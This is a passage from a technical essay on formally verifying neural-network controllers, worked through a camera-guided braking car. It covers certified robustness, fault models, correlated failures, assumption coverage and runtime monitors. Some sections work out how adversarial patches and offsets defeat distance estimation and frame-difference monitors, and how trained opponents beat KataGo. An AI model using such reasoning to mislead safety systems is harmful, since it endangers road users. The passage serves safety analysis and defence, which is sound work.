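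*Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (2020) finds that the size of the input set affects performance more than any other factor. Larger sets increase running time, memory use and over-approximation. Developers can make the set smaller by shrinking the image. *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation* (2024) reduces colour images of 224 by 224 pixels to greyscale images of 112 by 112, which cuts the number of values from 150,528 to 12,544. Its network has 234,136 parameters and locates the centre of a track in the image.

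*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), describes an annual competition between verifiers. Each task consists of a network, a precondition on its input, a postcondition on its output and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines fast propagation of linear bounds with systematic splitting. Another competitor, NNV, has added a method based on conformal prediction that handles large networks better but gives only probabilistic guarantees. Kaulen and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem.

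### Current certified scores

The scores below come from *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026). MNIST contains handwritten digits, and the other two test sets contain small colour photographs. The attack column gives the share of images on which a standard set of strong attacks failed.

| Test set | ε | Correct on unaltered images | Correct under attack | Certified |
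|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 98.85% | 94.64% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 40.06% | 31.14% | 28.19% |

These are the best certified scores in their comparison, except on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where SortNet, a network with a specialised structure, scores higher at 40.39%.

Developers have to train a network for certification. Melis and colleagues harden a "teacher" network by training it on attacked images, then train a second network to match the teacher's answers while keeping its own propagated bounds tight. For perturbations of up to 2/255, the CIFAR-10 teacher resists the attacks on 72.41% of images, more than the second network does. Yet the verifier could not certify the teacher on any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each, though it may well be robust on many of them.

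Other methods certify robustness in the ℓ2 norm. In a Lipschitz network, the output can change at most in proportion to the change in the input, so a certificate follows directly from the network's scores. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scales such networks to between one and two billion parameters and improves certified accuracy on ImageNet by up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz models at a radius of 1. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label. Using this method, *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports a certified accuracy of 32.7% on ImageNet at a radius of 1.5.

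Under an ℓ2 radius of 1.5, an attacker who changes all 150,528 values equally can move each by only 1.5/√150,528, or about 0.0039, which is about one step out of 255.

All these scores are for classifiers, and a distance network would need its own tests. Even the 65% for CIFAR-10 would be far too low for the car, which receives ten images a second and can crash because of one bad estimate.

### Attacks on a policy over time

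When a network chooses actions, an attacker can attack it at every step, and a mistake at one step can lead to a state where the next attack does more harm. Huan Zhang, Hongge Chen and colleagues model this as a state-adversarial Markov decision process in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020).

A Markov decision process has states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities. The adversarial version adds, for every state s, a set B(s) of states that an attacker may show the policy in place of s. The attacker is a function ν with ν(s) ∈ B(s). The policy chooses its action based on ν(s), but the reward and the next state depend on the true state s. The attacker tries to minimise the policy's expected total reward.

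This attacker is an error injector that can write only to the observation. For the car, s is the pair (d, v), and B(s) contains every pair (m, v) with |m − d| ≤ 1. The attacker does the most harm by reporting d + 1, which delays braking as long as the bound allows.

For a fixed policy, the problem of finding the most damaging attacker is an ordinary decision process, in which the attacker's action is the state it shows the policy and its reward is the policy's loss. Engineers can therefore train an attacker by reinforcement learning and use it as a test, although a failed attack doesn't prove that the policy is safe. Finding the best policy is harder because, with an attacker, there may be no policy that depends only on the current state and is optimal from every starting state, whereas an ordinary finite decision process always has one.

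The guarantee sought under the model is also weaker than a rely-guarantee specification, because it concerns expected reward. A policy can score well against the worst attacker and still hit the obstacle on some runs.

### Resistance that does not carry over

A certificate for one norm does not imply a useful certificate for another. On a 224 by 224 colour image, changing every value by 2/255 produces an ℓ2 change of about 3, twice the radius of 1.5. Conversely, an ℓ2 radius of 1 lets the attacker change one value from black to full brightness, which an ℓ∞ bound of 2/255 forbids.

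Experiments show the same problem in networks trained to resist attacks. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, found that training against one type of change gives no guarantee against others and sometimes makes a network more vulnerable to them. Networks they trained on MNIST against attacks in three norms at once were only about 50% accurate under attack. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, tested networks on attacks absent from their training, such as artificial fog and snow optimised to mislead them, and concluded that scores against norm-bounded attacks are not enough to judge a defence. In 2021, Delseny and colleagues reported that attackers had broken each published defence within a few weeks.

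Resistance can also be lost when one network learns from another. When Melis and colleagues trained a network to copy a hardened teacher on unaltered images only, its accuracy rose on such images but fell by more than 41 percentage points under attack. Networks trained on both unaltered and attacked images kept most of the teacher's resistance.

The permitted inputs are easy to define in Go, because the rules fix which moves an opponent may make and the program receives the exact board position. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) nevertheless trained opponents that beat KataGo, a program stronger than any human player, in more than 97% of games. The opponents won by leading KataGo into positions where it blundered badly, often by failing to protect a large ring of its own stones, though they did not play Go well in general. Human experts learned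 the method and used it to win without a computer's help, and it also worked against other strong programs.

*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (Tseng et al., 2024) then tested three defences: training on hand-made examples of the attack, repeated training against new attackers, and a different type of network. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood newly trained opponents. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the same ring pattern, so resistance to some attacks of this kind did not fully carry over to others.

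In rely-guarantee terms, every opponent satisfied the rely condition "all moves are legal". The programs lost because nobody had proved that they played well against every legal sequence of moves, and strong results against ordinary opponents did not guarantee it.

### An obstacle 20 m away that looks 80 m away

Suppose an attacker sticks a printed pattern to the back of a parked van, and the network's distance estimate is 80 m when the van is 20 m away. Assume first that the pattern multiplies every distance by four. At a true distance of 27 m, where the car would normally brake, the estimate is 108 m. The estimate falls to 28 m only when the van is 7 m away. Since the car covers 2 m between estimates, the brakes come on between 5 m and 7 m from the van. The square of the impact speed is between 400 − 16 · 7 = 288 and 400 − 16 · 5 = 320, so the car hits the van at 17 to 17.9 m/s.

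The pattern might instead work only within 20 m, for example because the camera cannot resolve it from farther away. By then the car is already braking, and if it began at 25.01 m, it has slowed to 17.9 m/s. The false estimate releases the brakes, and if the attack continues, the car hits the van at that speed. If the attack succeeds on only one frame, the car loses 1.8 m of braking distance and hits the van at about 5.3 m/s.

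To cover the first attack at the estimate, the engineer can use the rely condition m ≤ 4d when each estimate arrives and raise the threshold to 4 · 27 = 108 m. Any estimate above 108 m then means the van is more than 27 m away, and the earlier proof applies. But with accurate estimates, the car now stops 81 to 83 m from an ordinary parked van. An attacker also has no reason to stop at a factor of four, and a factor of five would require a threshold of 135 m.

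A certificate that bounds pixel changes does not cover a pattern placed in the scene. If the camera's image is 224 pixels wide and spans 60 degrees, one pixel covers about 10 cm at a distance of 20 m. A pattern half a metre square then fills about 5 by 5 pixels, or 75 of the image's 150,528 colour values. That is only 0.05% of the image, but the pattern may change those values by almost their full range. This is far outside an ℓ∞ bound of 8/255, and the ℓ2 change can reach √75, or about 8.7. A network certified at both 8/255 and an ℓ2 radius of 1.5 could still estimate the distance as 80 m.

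The engineer could define a set that does contain the pattern by letting the pixels in any one 5-by-5 square take any values. The verifier would then have to check all 48,400 positions of the square in each photograph. The pattern also fills more pixels as the car approaches, about 10 by 10 at 10 m, so a limit fixed in metres corresponds to a different limit in pixels at each distance.

If the attack succeeds, no change to the braking rule can fully compensate, because a real obstacle 80 m away and the altered van 20 m away produce the same estimate. At a given speed, a rule that uses only the latest estimate must brake for both or for neither.

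## Where bounded and listed fault assumptions fail for neural networks

The braking car is safe only if its fault model is right to exclude errors as large as 60 m. Classical fault tolerance, which engineers developed mainly for hardware, depends on its fault models in the same way. In *The Fault Hypothesis for the Time-Triggered Architecture*, Kopetz (2004) calls the fault model the most important document in the design of a fault-tolerant system. This document records which parts fail as one unit, how and how often they fail, how the system detects a failure, and how long recovery takes.

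Such a document is credible for hardware because of four assumptions: faults come from outside the component that has to tolerate them, engineers can list the faults in advance, small disturbances have small effects, and faults are rare and independent. All four are much less reliable for a network that takes images as input.

### A fault in a component that works as built

Mazzara's error injector represents only the environment, so his model excludes internal malfunctions and processes that detect and repair their own errors. This limit matters little for a hand-written braking rule, because someone can prove the rule correct. A worn contact or a bit flipped by radiation changes a part that used to work, and engineers can find the damage by comparing the part with its original design.

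Mazzara's cruise-control example relies on something reporting the fault. The program compares the car's speed with a target, adjusts the engine and then checks a result code. If the code is anything other than "OK", the abnormal layer switches the system off. A network that misreads the van produces no error code. It performs every multiplication correctly and returns 80 m as an ordinary number. A second computer running the same network would also return 80 m, so comparing the two would not reveal the error.

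Delseny and colleagues distinguish three errors that come from learning itself, in addition to ordinary input and rounding errors:

- Approximation error arises when no network of the chosen type can match the true relation between images and distances.
- Estimation error arises because the training images are only a sample. They might contain no low trailers, for example.
- Optimisation error arises when training stops at weights that are not the best ones for those images.

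Data rather than instructions determine most of what a network does, so none of these faults is a line of code that someone could correct.

An engineer can answer this objection by treating the network as part of the environment, as in the braking example, but someone still has to find a limit on the network's errors. This approach also doesn't work when the network chooses the brake command, unless the engineer adds a separate component to check the command.

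### What a list of faults leaves out

In a failure-mode analysis, engineers list the ways each part of a system can fail and trace the effects. A resistor can break the circuit, short it or drift from its rated value. The list is short because the physics of a resistor allows few other failures, and decades of experience with failed parts support it. For computer chips, Kopetz cites millions of fault-injection experiments over more than ten years, in which researchers bombarded chips with alpha particles or forced false signals onto their pins.

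A list of faults can also be nearly complete for a network if it describes only the output. Dong and colleagues analysed an underwater inspection robot with HAZOP, a method that applies a fixed set of guide words to every flow of data. For the flow from object detection to path planning, the guide words are "too late", "wrong value" and "no value". They attribute a wrong value to "misclassification", with consequences ranging from erratic navigation to a collision. But this one entry covers murky water, an unfamiliar type of pipe and everything else that could mislead the network. Their fault tree, which calculates the probability of an accident from the probabilities of its causes, treats misclassification as a basic event, meaning one that is not broken down further. A single probability replaces the list of causes, and it is valid only for the mix of conditions it describes.

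The car industry's standard for hazards of this kind is ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality". It covers systems that cause harm without malfunctioning, because their design is inadequate for the situation. The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. Developers are supposed to change the design to reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios, and to search for unknown ones, which a failure-mode analysis cannot list, until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

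*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes how to build a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use. Developers must predict the network's erroneous outputs, log them and show that the system stays safe when they occur. They must also justify why the behaviours they have identified are sufficient. AMLAS suggests that the safety analysis of the whole system can inform this justification, but that analysis cannot prove that no hazard was overlooked.

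They also explain why the list is hard to complete. When a network takes over a driver's judgement, there is a "semantic gap" between what people want from it and what they have written down. In one example, the requirement to identify pedestrians becomes a requirement that the box drawn around a pedestrian be at most 10% larger than necessary. That wording doesn't specify whether the box around a person pushing a bicycle should include the bicycle.

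Explicit requirements can be incomplete even for a narrow task. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm that grasps space debris. Its developers checked 20 requirements, but experiments on a physical testbed exposed hardware limitations in requirements that had appeared satisfactory in simulation.

The best argument for a bound such as |m − d| ≤ 1 is that it does not have to name the causes of error, so it also covers causes nobody has thought of. But designers must then show that the bound holds, instead of showing that the list is complete, and unlisted situations are the most likely to break it.

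### Small changes with large effects

Brake tests at a few speeds are enough because friction changes gradually. The corresponding property of a network N is a small Lipschitz constant, the smallest number K for which

|N(x′) − N(x)| ≤ K · ‖x′ − x‖

holds for every pair of images x and x′. If K is known, one test covers many images. An estimate within 0.4 m of the truth for one photograph stays within 1 m for every image of the same scene that lies no farther than 0.6/K away.

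Each layer's weights can stretch the difference between two inputs by at most a certain factor, and the ReLU function never stretches it, so multiplying the layers' factors gives an upper bound on K. If each of ten layers can at most double a difference, then K ≤ 1,024. The true value is usually much lower, because the differences that one layer stretches most are rarely those that the next layer stretches most. Dong and colleagues mention a method that estimates the constant only near a given image and uses the estimate to derive a lower bound on the change an attacker needs.

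Developers can train networks to have a small Lipschitz constant, but accurate perception limits how small it can be. In a camera image 224 pixels wide that spans 60 degrees, a van 2 m wide and 2 m high at a distance of 27 m fills about 14 by 14 pixels, or 588 colour values. If each value differs by 0.3 from the road behind the van, on a scale from 0 to 1, the ℓ2 distance between the images with and without the van is 0.3 · √588, or about 7.3. In fog the colours may differ by only 0.02, which reduces the distance to about 0.5.

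A network that correctly reports 27 m for the van in fog and 200 m for the empty road must change its estimate by 173 m over the short distance between the two pictures. This requires a Lipschitz constant of at least 350, and somewhere between the pictures, a change of 0.003 in the input must move the estimate by at least 1 m.

Hardware sometimes breaks this assumption too. Kopetz describes a car with a separate electronically controlled brake at each wheel. A faulty computer sends a brake command slightly outside the specified timing or voltage. Because each wheel's receiver accepts a slightly different range, the left wheels brake, the right wheels do not, and the car turns. Experiments have produced failures of this type. Kopetz's remedy for timing errors is an independent guardian that either silences the faulty node or lets a proper message through, so that all receivers get the same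 thing. The guardian works because the specification defines when a message is due, but nobody has a comparable specification for a proper image of a van.

### Bad frames come in runs

Hardware components mostly fail through physical wear, and *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* notes that engineers generally accept that such failures are independent. Kopetz assumes that a chip fails permanently less than once in 10 million hours. If failures are independent, the probability that two particular chips fail in the same hour is below 1 in 100 trillion, so a design that tolerates one failure at a time is reasonable.

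Suppose the network misreads 1% of images, and the braking rule can handle three misread images in a row but not four. If the errors are independent, the probability that any four consecutive images are all misread is 0.01⁴, or 0.00000001. But successive images show almost the same scene. If each misreading is followed by another with probability 0.95, the probability of four in a row is 0.01 · 0.95³, or about 0.0086, more than 800,000 times as high.

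The error rate is 1% in both cases, so readers cannot tell them apart from a test report that gives only this rate. With the higher persistence, misreadings come in runs that average 20 images. At ten images a second, an average run lasts two seconds, during which a car at 20 m/s travels 40 m. Runs are separated by more than three minutes of good images on average, so a short test drive might not include a run.

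Voting over time has the same problem. The median of five consecutive estimates can fail if three or more are bad. The probability of this is 0.00001 if errors are independent but 0.0099 if they persist from image to image, which is almost the same as the probability that a single estimate is bad.

Hawkins and colleagues describe a pedestrian detector that cannot reach its required accuracy of 80% on every frame, so the car uses the majority result over several frames. If each frame were right with probability 0.8 and errors were independent, a majority of five would be right 94% of the time. But if a pedestrian's coat matches the wall behind her, the detector may miss her in all five frames, and the majority result would then be wrong too.

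The conformal method handles runs of bad frames correctly if engineers use only the largest error from each approach. It still requires the approaches to be exchangeable, which they are not if one foggy morning affects every car in a city. All the cars in a fleet may also run a network with the same weights and share its mistakes, whereas a worn brake affects only one car.

### Errors that redundant networks share

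Engineers often protect against hardware faults by installing three units and taking a majority vote. The software counterpart is N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification and a voter compares the outputs. The expected gain in reliability depends on the assumption that the programs fail independently.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this assumption. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs that decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the task with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, since a common set might have filtered out shared faults. The researchers then ran all the programs on one million random inputs. Six programs never failed, and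 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, yet on some inputs eight of the 27 failed together.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment by having coding agents from five vendors write 69 programs to the same specification. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) compares the number of inputs on which two or more programs failed with the number expected if failures were independent.

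| Programs | Expected | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Students, Pascal | 127 | 1,255 |
| Coding agents, Pascal | 6 | 426 |
| Coding agents, Python | 57 | 424 |
| Coding agents, Rust | 6 | 424 |

Some proponents of N-version programming criticised the original experiment. Knight and Leveson called some of the critics' statements inaccurate in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The replication, which used different programmers and two further languages, supports the original finding. The blog post points out that a shared specification may cause some of the common mistakes.

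Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, and the students did name similar parts as the most difficult. A short calculation shows how much this matters for networks. Suppose 1% of images are foggy, and each of two networks misreads half of the foggy images and 0.5% of the clear ones. Each network is then wrong on about 1% of all images. Even if their errors are independent within each kind of weather, both are wrong on

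0.01 · 0.5² + 0.99 · 0.005² = 0.0025

of the images. That is 25 times the 0.0001 that overall independence would give. In general, the probability that both fail is the square of the average error rate plus the variance of the error rate across situations. Any variation in difficulty that affects both networks therefore makes joint failures more common.

These experiments concern programs, and networks can also fail together for other reasons. Developers often train them on the same public photographs, and an incorrect label misleads every network that learns from it. The ring attack on the Go program KataGo also beat other strong Go programs, so separate training did not remove that weakness.

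Redundancy can still help. In the fog calculation, the two networks are wrong together only a quarter as often as one network is wrong alone. Two versions can also help without a vote. Knight and Leveson mention a Swedish railway system that runs two programs and turns the signals red if their results differ, so it stays safe unless both programs make the same mistake. Sensors that work on different physical principles offer more protection than two networks behind one camera, because a printed pattern that misleads the camera has little effect on a radar. But heavy rain can degrade a camera and a laser sensor at once, so the engineer still has to look for common causes of failure.

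### How assumption coverage limits a proof

Assumption coverage is the probability that the fault model holds, given that a fault occurs. Powell introduced the idea in 1992. Powell (2004), in *Matching Distributed System Models to Reality*, expresses its consequence in a formula. If S is the required property and X the set of assumptions, then

P(S) = P(S | X) · P(X) + ε.

A perfect proof makes P(S | X) equal to 1. The term ε covers cases where an assumption fails but the system happens to stay safe. The proof provides no evidence about those cases, so it can support a reliability of at most P(X).

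Suppose something disturbs the camera or the network on 1% of approaches, and the estimate stays within its bound in 95% of these cases. The coverage is 95%, and P(X) is 1 − 0.01 · 0.05 = 0.9995. In a fleet that makes 10,000 approaches a day, the braking proof does not apply to five of them, and a more careful proof would not change that number. Coverage is a probability, and rely conditions cannot distinguish environments that produce the same traces with different probabilities, so coverage has to be stated as a separate claim alongside the specification.

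Powell uses redundant computers to show how coverage affects a design. Each computer fails once in five years on average, and a mission lasts ten hours. If a design assumes that a failed computer crashes, so that it stops and sends nothing, two computers are enough to tolerate one failure. If the design assumes that a failed computer may send anything, including different messages to different receivers, it needs four. The table applies Powell's model to these figures and gives the expected number of system failures in a billion missions, with every violated assumption counted as a system failure.

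| Design | 99% of failures are crashes | 99.99% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two computers, tolerating one crash | 4,600 | 98 | 52 |
| Three computers, tolerating two crashes | 6,800 | 68 | 0.01 |
| Four computers, tolerating one failure of any kind | 310 | 310 | 310 |

When 99% of failures are crashes, adding a third computer makes the crash-only design worse, because it is one more unit that can fail in some other way. The four-computer design does much better because it makes no assumption about how a computer fails. But when every failure is a crash, the four-computer design is the worst of the three. Powell points out that a more permissive assumption has higher coverage but does not always make the system more dependable.

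The four-computer design still assumes that at most one computer fails, and a common cause can make several fail at once. If all four ran copies of the same network, the assumption would hold for broken chips but not for a misread van, because every copy would make the same mistake.

The same trade-off applies to the car's error bound. A 12 m bound has at least as much coverage as a 1 m bound, but it makes the car brake earlier.

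### Coverage in situations nobody has sampled

For hardware, engineers can measure the coverage of a fault assumption by injecting faults. Kopetz reports that without an error detector, about 50 failures are silent in the time domain for every one that is not, so the assumption of silence has a coverage of about 98%. With a local guardian, the ratio rises to about 1,000 to 1, or 99.9%. The experimenters know where on the chip they are injecting faults and can work through the chip systematically.

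A network's faults depend on the scene, so engineers have to sample scenes. Suppose 1,000 kinds of unusual situation can each push the estimate past its bound, and each kind occurs once in a million approaches. Together they affect one approach in 1,000. In 10,000 test approaches, the engineers will encounter about ten of these kinds. If they retrain the network until it handles all ten, 990 remain, and the rate of dangerous errors falls by only 1%.

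The Good–Turing estimator, which I. J. Good published in 1953, estimates the total probability of all kinds not yet seen. The estimate is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations. Here that is 10/10,000, or one in 1,000, which is close to the true value. Engineers can therefore estimate how often new kinds will appear, but not what they will be.

The estimate is valid only if future journeys involve the same mix of situations as the tests. Today's tests cannot include an attacker's pattern or a vehicle not yet on sale, so they cannot be used to estimate how likely either is. The engineers also have to recognise every dangerous situation when it occurs, so they need an independent measurement of the true distance on each approach.

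Kopetz's target for a critical system is one failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Nobody can test a whole system to that level, so he combines measured failure rates of the components with a mathematical model of how they fail together. The model assumes that the components fail independently. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming that programs fail independently at such levels of reliability. The assumption is even harder to justify for networks that share training data.

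### A last layer that assumes nothing

The strongest reply to all these objections is to add a final layer whose rely condition is "true". Examples are the sluice gate's limit on its motor and the car's rule to brake on any short or overdue estimate. No fault can make this condition false, so its coverage is 100%.

Such a layer still constrains the controller after a bad estimate has ended its normal obligations, but it cannot guarantee that the car avoids the obstacle. The assumption "True" permits every environment step, including one that takes the distance from 30 m to zero, and no program can prevent that. The layer can therefore make guarantees only about the commands that the program issues, not about the car's speed, the gate's position or anything else that the environment can change.

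Even those do not remain if "true" is read strictly, because it also permits the environment to overwrite the brake command or stop the clock. The layer has to assume that the computer works, meaning that the program's own variables keep their values and its timer runs. Kopetz assumes that a computer may suffer a brief fault about once in 1,000 hours, and that such a fault can leave a lasting error in the stored state. He therefore has redundant computers vote on their state at regular intervals.

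A guarantee about the physical world needs at least a weak assumption. If the brakes always slow the car by at least 2 m/s² and its speed never exceeds 20 m/s, it stops within 100 m of starting to brake, unless it hits something first. The braking assumption holds on most wet roads but can fail on an icy hill. Limiting the engine's power instead limits the car's speed only if the road is not too steep.

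Kopetz's last resort has the same structure. If the fault model turns out to be wrong, his systems start a "never-give-up" strategy, for which the designers write a second fault model. His example is a disturbance that disables all communication and more than one computer, but only for a limited time, so even this strategy depends on an assumption about how long the disturbance lasts.

### Restricting where the car may drive

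Nobody can list every hazard on public roads, so another response is to restrict the operating domain until the list of hazards within it is complete. Hawkins and colleagues describe a car whose pedestrian detector is meant only for daylight. The car measures the light level and hands control back to the driver when the light is too low.

Restricting the domain can succeed completely for a network with measured inputs, as in the study of airborne collision avoidance, where the verifier covered the whole domain. For a network that takes camera images, a restriction to daylight limits only one of the many things that affect the picture. Low sun, a printed pattern and a trailer carrying a large mirror can all occur in daylight. Engineers can exclude each of these only after somebody has thought of it, so a domain defined by exclusions is no more complete than a list of faults.

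It is better to define a domain by what it contains. In a fenced yard with fixed lighting and three types of vehicle, the engineers can photograph every vehicle from every direction. Suppose only 20 kinds of unusual situation remain, and each occurs once in 2,000 approaches. Ten thousand test approaches would then have about an 87% chance of revealing all 20, whereas testing in the earlier example revealed ten of 1,000 kinds. The fence, the lighting and the list of vehicles also become assumptions, but people can inspect them.

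Most cars cannot stay in a yard, and on a public road they can reach the boundary of the domain quickly. At 20 m/s, a car that enters an unlit tunnel travels 100 m in the five seconds that a driver might need to take over. Unless the light sensor gave its warning before the tunnel, the network would be estimating distances in the dark for those five seconds.

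## Monitoring the assumptions and falling back when they fail

A monitor checks during operation whether an assumption or a guarantee still holds. The light sensor that makes a car hand control back to its driver in the dark is one example. A layered specification needs a monitor wherever its layers require different behaviour, such as a speed cap for fog. The wet-road layer works without one.

### Whether a program should check its own assumptions

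Michael Jackson, one of the three originators of the HJJ method, objected to such checks in a conversation that Burns and colleagues report. If every program had to test its own precondition, a sensible design would split the program into one routine that performs the test and another that does the work. The working routine would still have the same precondition, so it would need a test too, and the splitting would never end.

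Burns and colleagues agree and apply the objection to rely conditions. They regard an assumption as an invitation to the developer to ignore certain situations, and they expect whoever deploys the system to prove that these situations do not arise. They accept extra checks if the specification includes them, which ends the regress because a routine performs only the checks its specification lists.

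The argument is weaker for a learned controller, because nobody who deploys the car can prove that the network's error stays within 1 m. A specified check is therefore more useful here than for a sluice gate. The check also adds assumptions, such as that the light sensor works, which the engineer has to record as further rely conditions.

A monitor's specification needs some tolerance. The sluice gate's top and bottom sensors should never both be on, but a program cannot read them at exactly the same instant. Burns and colleagues therefore distinguish what a monitor may report from what it must report. In a time band with precision ρ, it must report the fault if both sensors are on for longer than ρ, and it may report a shorter overlap, which could be a flicker. A similar rule for the car would be that the monitor may raise an alarm after one bad estimate and must raise it after five in a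 row. The engineer can use the limit of five in a proof.

### What to monitor

A monitor for the braking car can examine the images, the error of the estimates or the safety margin.

An image monitor scores how much each picture differs from the training pictures. This doesn't require knowing the true distance, but an unusual picture may still produce a good distance estimate, and an ordinary-looking one may produce a bad one.

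The proof depends on the error |m − d|, but the software has no access to d. Zheng and colleagues point out that some verified properties cannot be monitored because they depend on hidden physical states or on the future, or because the check would take too long. A radar could supply a second distance measurement. Without one, the monitor can compare successive estimates. At a steady 20 m/s the distance falls by 2 m per frame, and two errors of at most 1 m can change this by at most 2 m, so estimates within that error fall by 0 to 4 m per frame. The printed pattern that multiplies every distance by four makes the estimates fall by 8 m per frame, so the monitor can detect it from two images.

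Smaller errors take more frames to detect. If every estimate is 20% too long, the estimates fall by 2.4 m per frame, which looks normal. Over six frames, however, they fall by 14.4 m, while good estimates could fall by at most 14 m. An attacker who adds a constant 60 m to every estimate passes this check no matter how many frames it covers.

The safety margin measures how close the car is to a state from which it can no longer stop. Mitsch's *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning* describes how ModelPlex, which derives a formula for permitted actions from a safety proof, can also produce monitors. These monitors are formulas without quantifiers, so a computer can evaluate them quickly from current measurements. Some check the controller's commands and others check the environment, for example whether the brakes slow the car as much as the proof assumes.

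A numerical version gives each command a margin, which for "don't brake" is d − v/10 − v²/16, provided the car does not speed up. At 20 m/s, the margin is 3 m when the obstacle is 30 m away and −1 m when it is 26 m away. If the margin is negative, the car will hit the obstacle unless a fallback controller replaces the command. This is a simpler controller that takes over when a monitor reports a problem. But the car has to calculate the margin from its estimate m, so if m is 60 m too long, the margin is also 60 m too large.

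### Missed alarms and false alarms

The engineer also has to decide how much evidence should trigger an alarm. Suppose a monitor flags 90% of images with a bad estimate and 2% of images with a good one, and each flag is independent of the others. It raises an alarm when enough of the latest five images are flagged. At ten images a second, it checks 36,000 such groups in an hour.

| Flags needed | Chance that five bad images raise no alarm | False alarms per hour, at most |
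|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.05% | 140 |
| 3 | 0.9% | 2.8 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.03 |
| 5 | 41% | 0.0001 |

If the network fails once in 100 hours, a monitor that needs three flags may raise 280 false alarms for every real failure. Requiring four flags reduces this to about three false alarms, but the monitor then misses one failure in twelve.

The assumption that errors are independent from one image to the next is as doubtful for the monitor as for the network. If the monitor fails to flag a van in one image, it will probably fail to flag it in the next. In the extreme case, where the monitor always flags either all five images or none, it misses 10% of failures no matter how many of the five must be flagged.

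Zheng and colleagues recommend setting such limits from tests near the known failure regions, and stress that a limit found this way is evidence, not a formal guarantee.

### Handing over control or replacing an action

Run-time assurance lets the learned controller act only while a monitor finds that the conditions for trusting it hold. Zheng and colleagues build on the older Simplex architecture, which switches to a verified fallback controller when these conditions fail. The fallback might brake, hover or continue at low speed. It can be much less capable than the network because it is meant to be simple enough to prove safe.

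Shielding leaves the network in control and replaces only its unsafe actions. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) builds shields from GR(1) specifications. A synthesis tool first computes the winning region, the set of states from which some controller can meet all the guarantees as long as the environment satisfies the assumptions. At each step, the shield accepts the network's action if it obeys the safety guarantees and keeps the system in this region. Otherwise, the shield substitutes an acceptable action, which it picks at random or by the network's ranking.

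While the assumptions hold, an acceptable action always exists. The shield also keeps the liveness goals achievable, but it does not force the network to achieve them, so a car that could safely drive on may remain stopped.

For the first version of the car, whose network receives the true distance and speed, a shield would force braking whenever d ≤ v²/16 + v/10. This protects against bad decisions when the state is known, but not against a bad estimate of the distance, because the shield also depends on that estimate. In general, a shield works on a simplified description of the state, and its guarantee holds only if that description is correct.

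The two mechanisms therefore suit different failures, and Zheng and colleagues suggest combining them. A shield can correct single actions, and the fallback can take over when the assumptions about perception fail.

### The distance an alarm costs

A monitor that needs five images takes half a second to raise an alarm, during which a car at 20 m/s travels 10 m. Suppose the last good estimate is 28.01 m when the true distance is 27.01 m, and all later estimates are far too large. When the alarm comes, the obstacle is 17.01 m away. Even if the fallback brakes at once at 8 m/s², the car hits the obstacle at 11.3 m/s.

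The braking threshold must include this delay. The 10 m travelled before the alarm replaces the 2 m travelled before the next estimate, so the threshold becomes 25 + 10 + 1 = 36 m. If the last good estimate was above 36 m, the true distance was above 35 m, and more than 25 m remain when the fallback starts to brake. For a monitor that needs n images, the threshold is v²/(2b) + nvT + e, where b is the deceleration the fallback can achieve. A fallback that brakes at only 5 m/s² would need a threshold of 40 + 10 + 1 = 51 m.

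The drawback is that the car now stops farther from the obstacle on every ordinary approach. When its brakes work and decelerate it at exactly 8 m/s², it stops 8 to 12 m away, compared with at most 4 m under the old threshold. The obstacle must also come into view more than 33 m away, in case the first estimate is bad.

The fallback must keep the brakes on until the car has stopped, and the normal rule should do the same once braking has begun. Otherwise, four bad images mid-stop could release the brakes for 0.4 seconds without an alarm. The new threshold allows for only one such interruption.

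The budget covers only alarms that arrive on time. The monitor that needs three flags raises no alarm within five images in 0.9% of failures. A proof that includes this monitor therefore needs the rely condition that the monitor always responds within five bad images. Like the 1 m error bound, this condition is based on tests.

### Detecting the shift or monitoring the danger

Many monitors for neural networks check for distribution shift and make the network abstain when they find it. Lin and Lee object to this on two grounds. First, a shift does not always lead to a failure, so the monitor raises unnecessary alarms, and in hospitals such alarms have made staff less responsive and put patients at risk. Second, if the network abstains when no person is there to take over, nobody acts.

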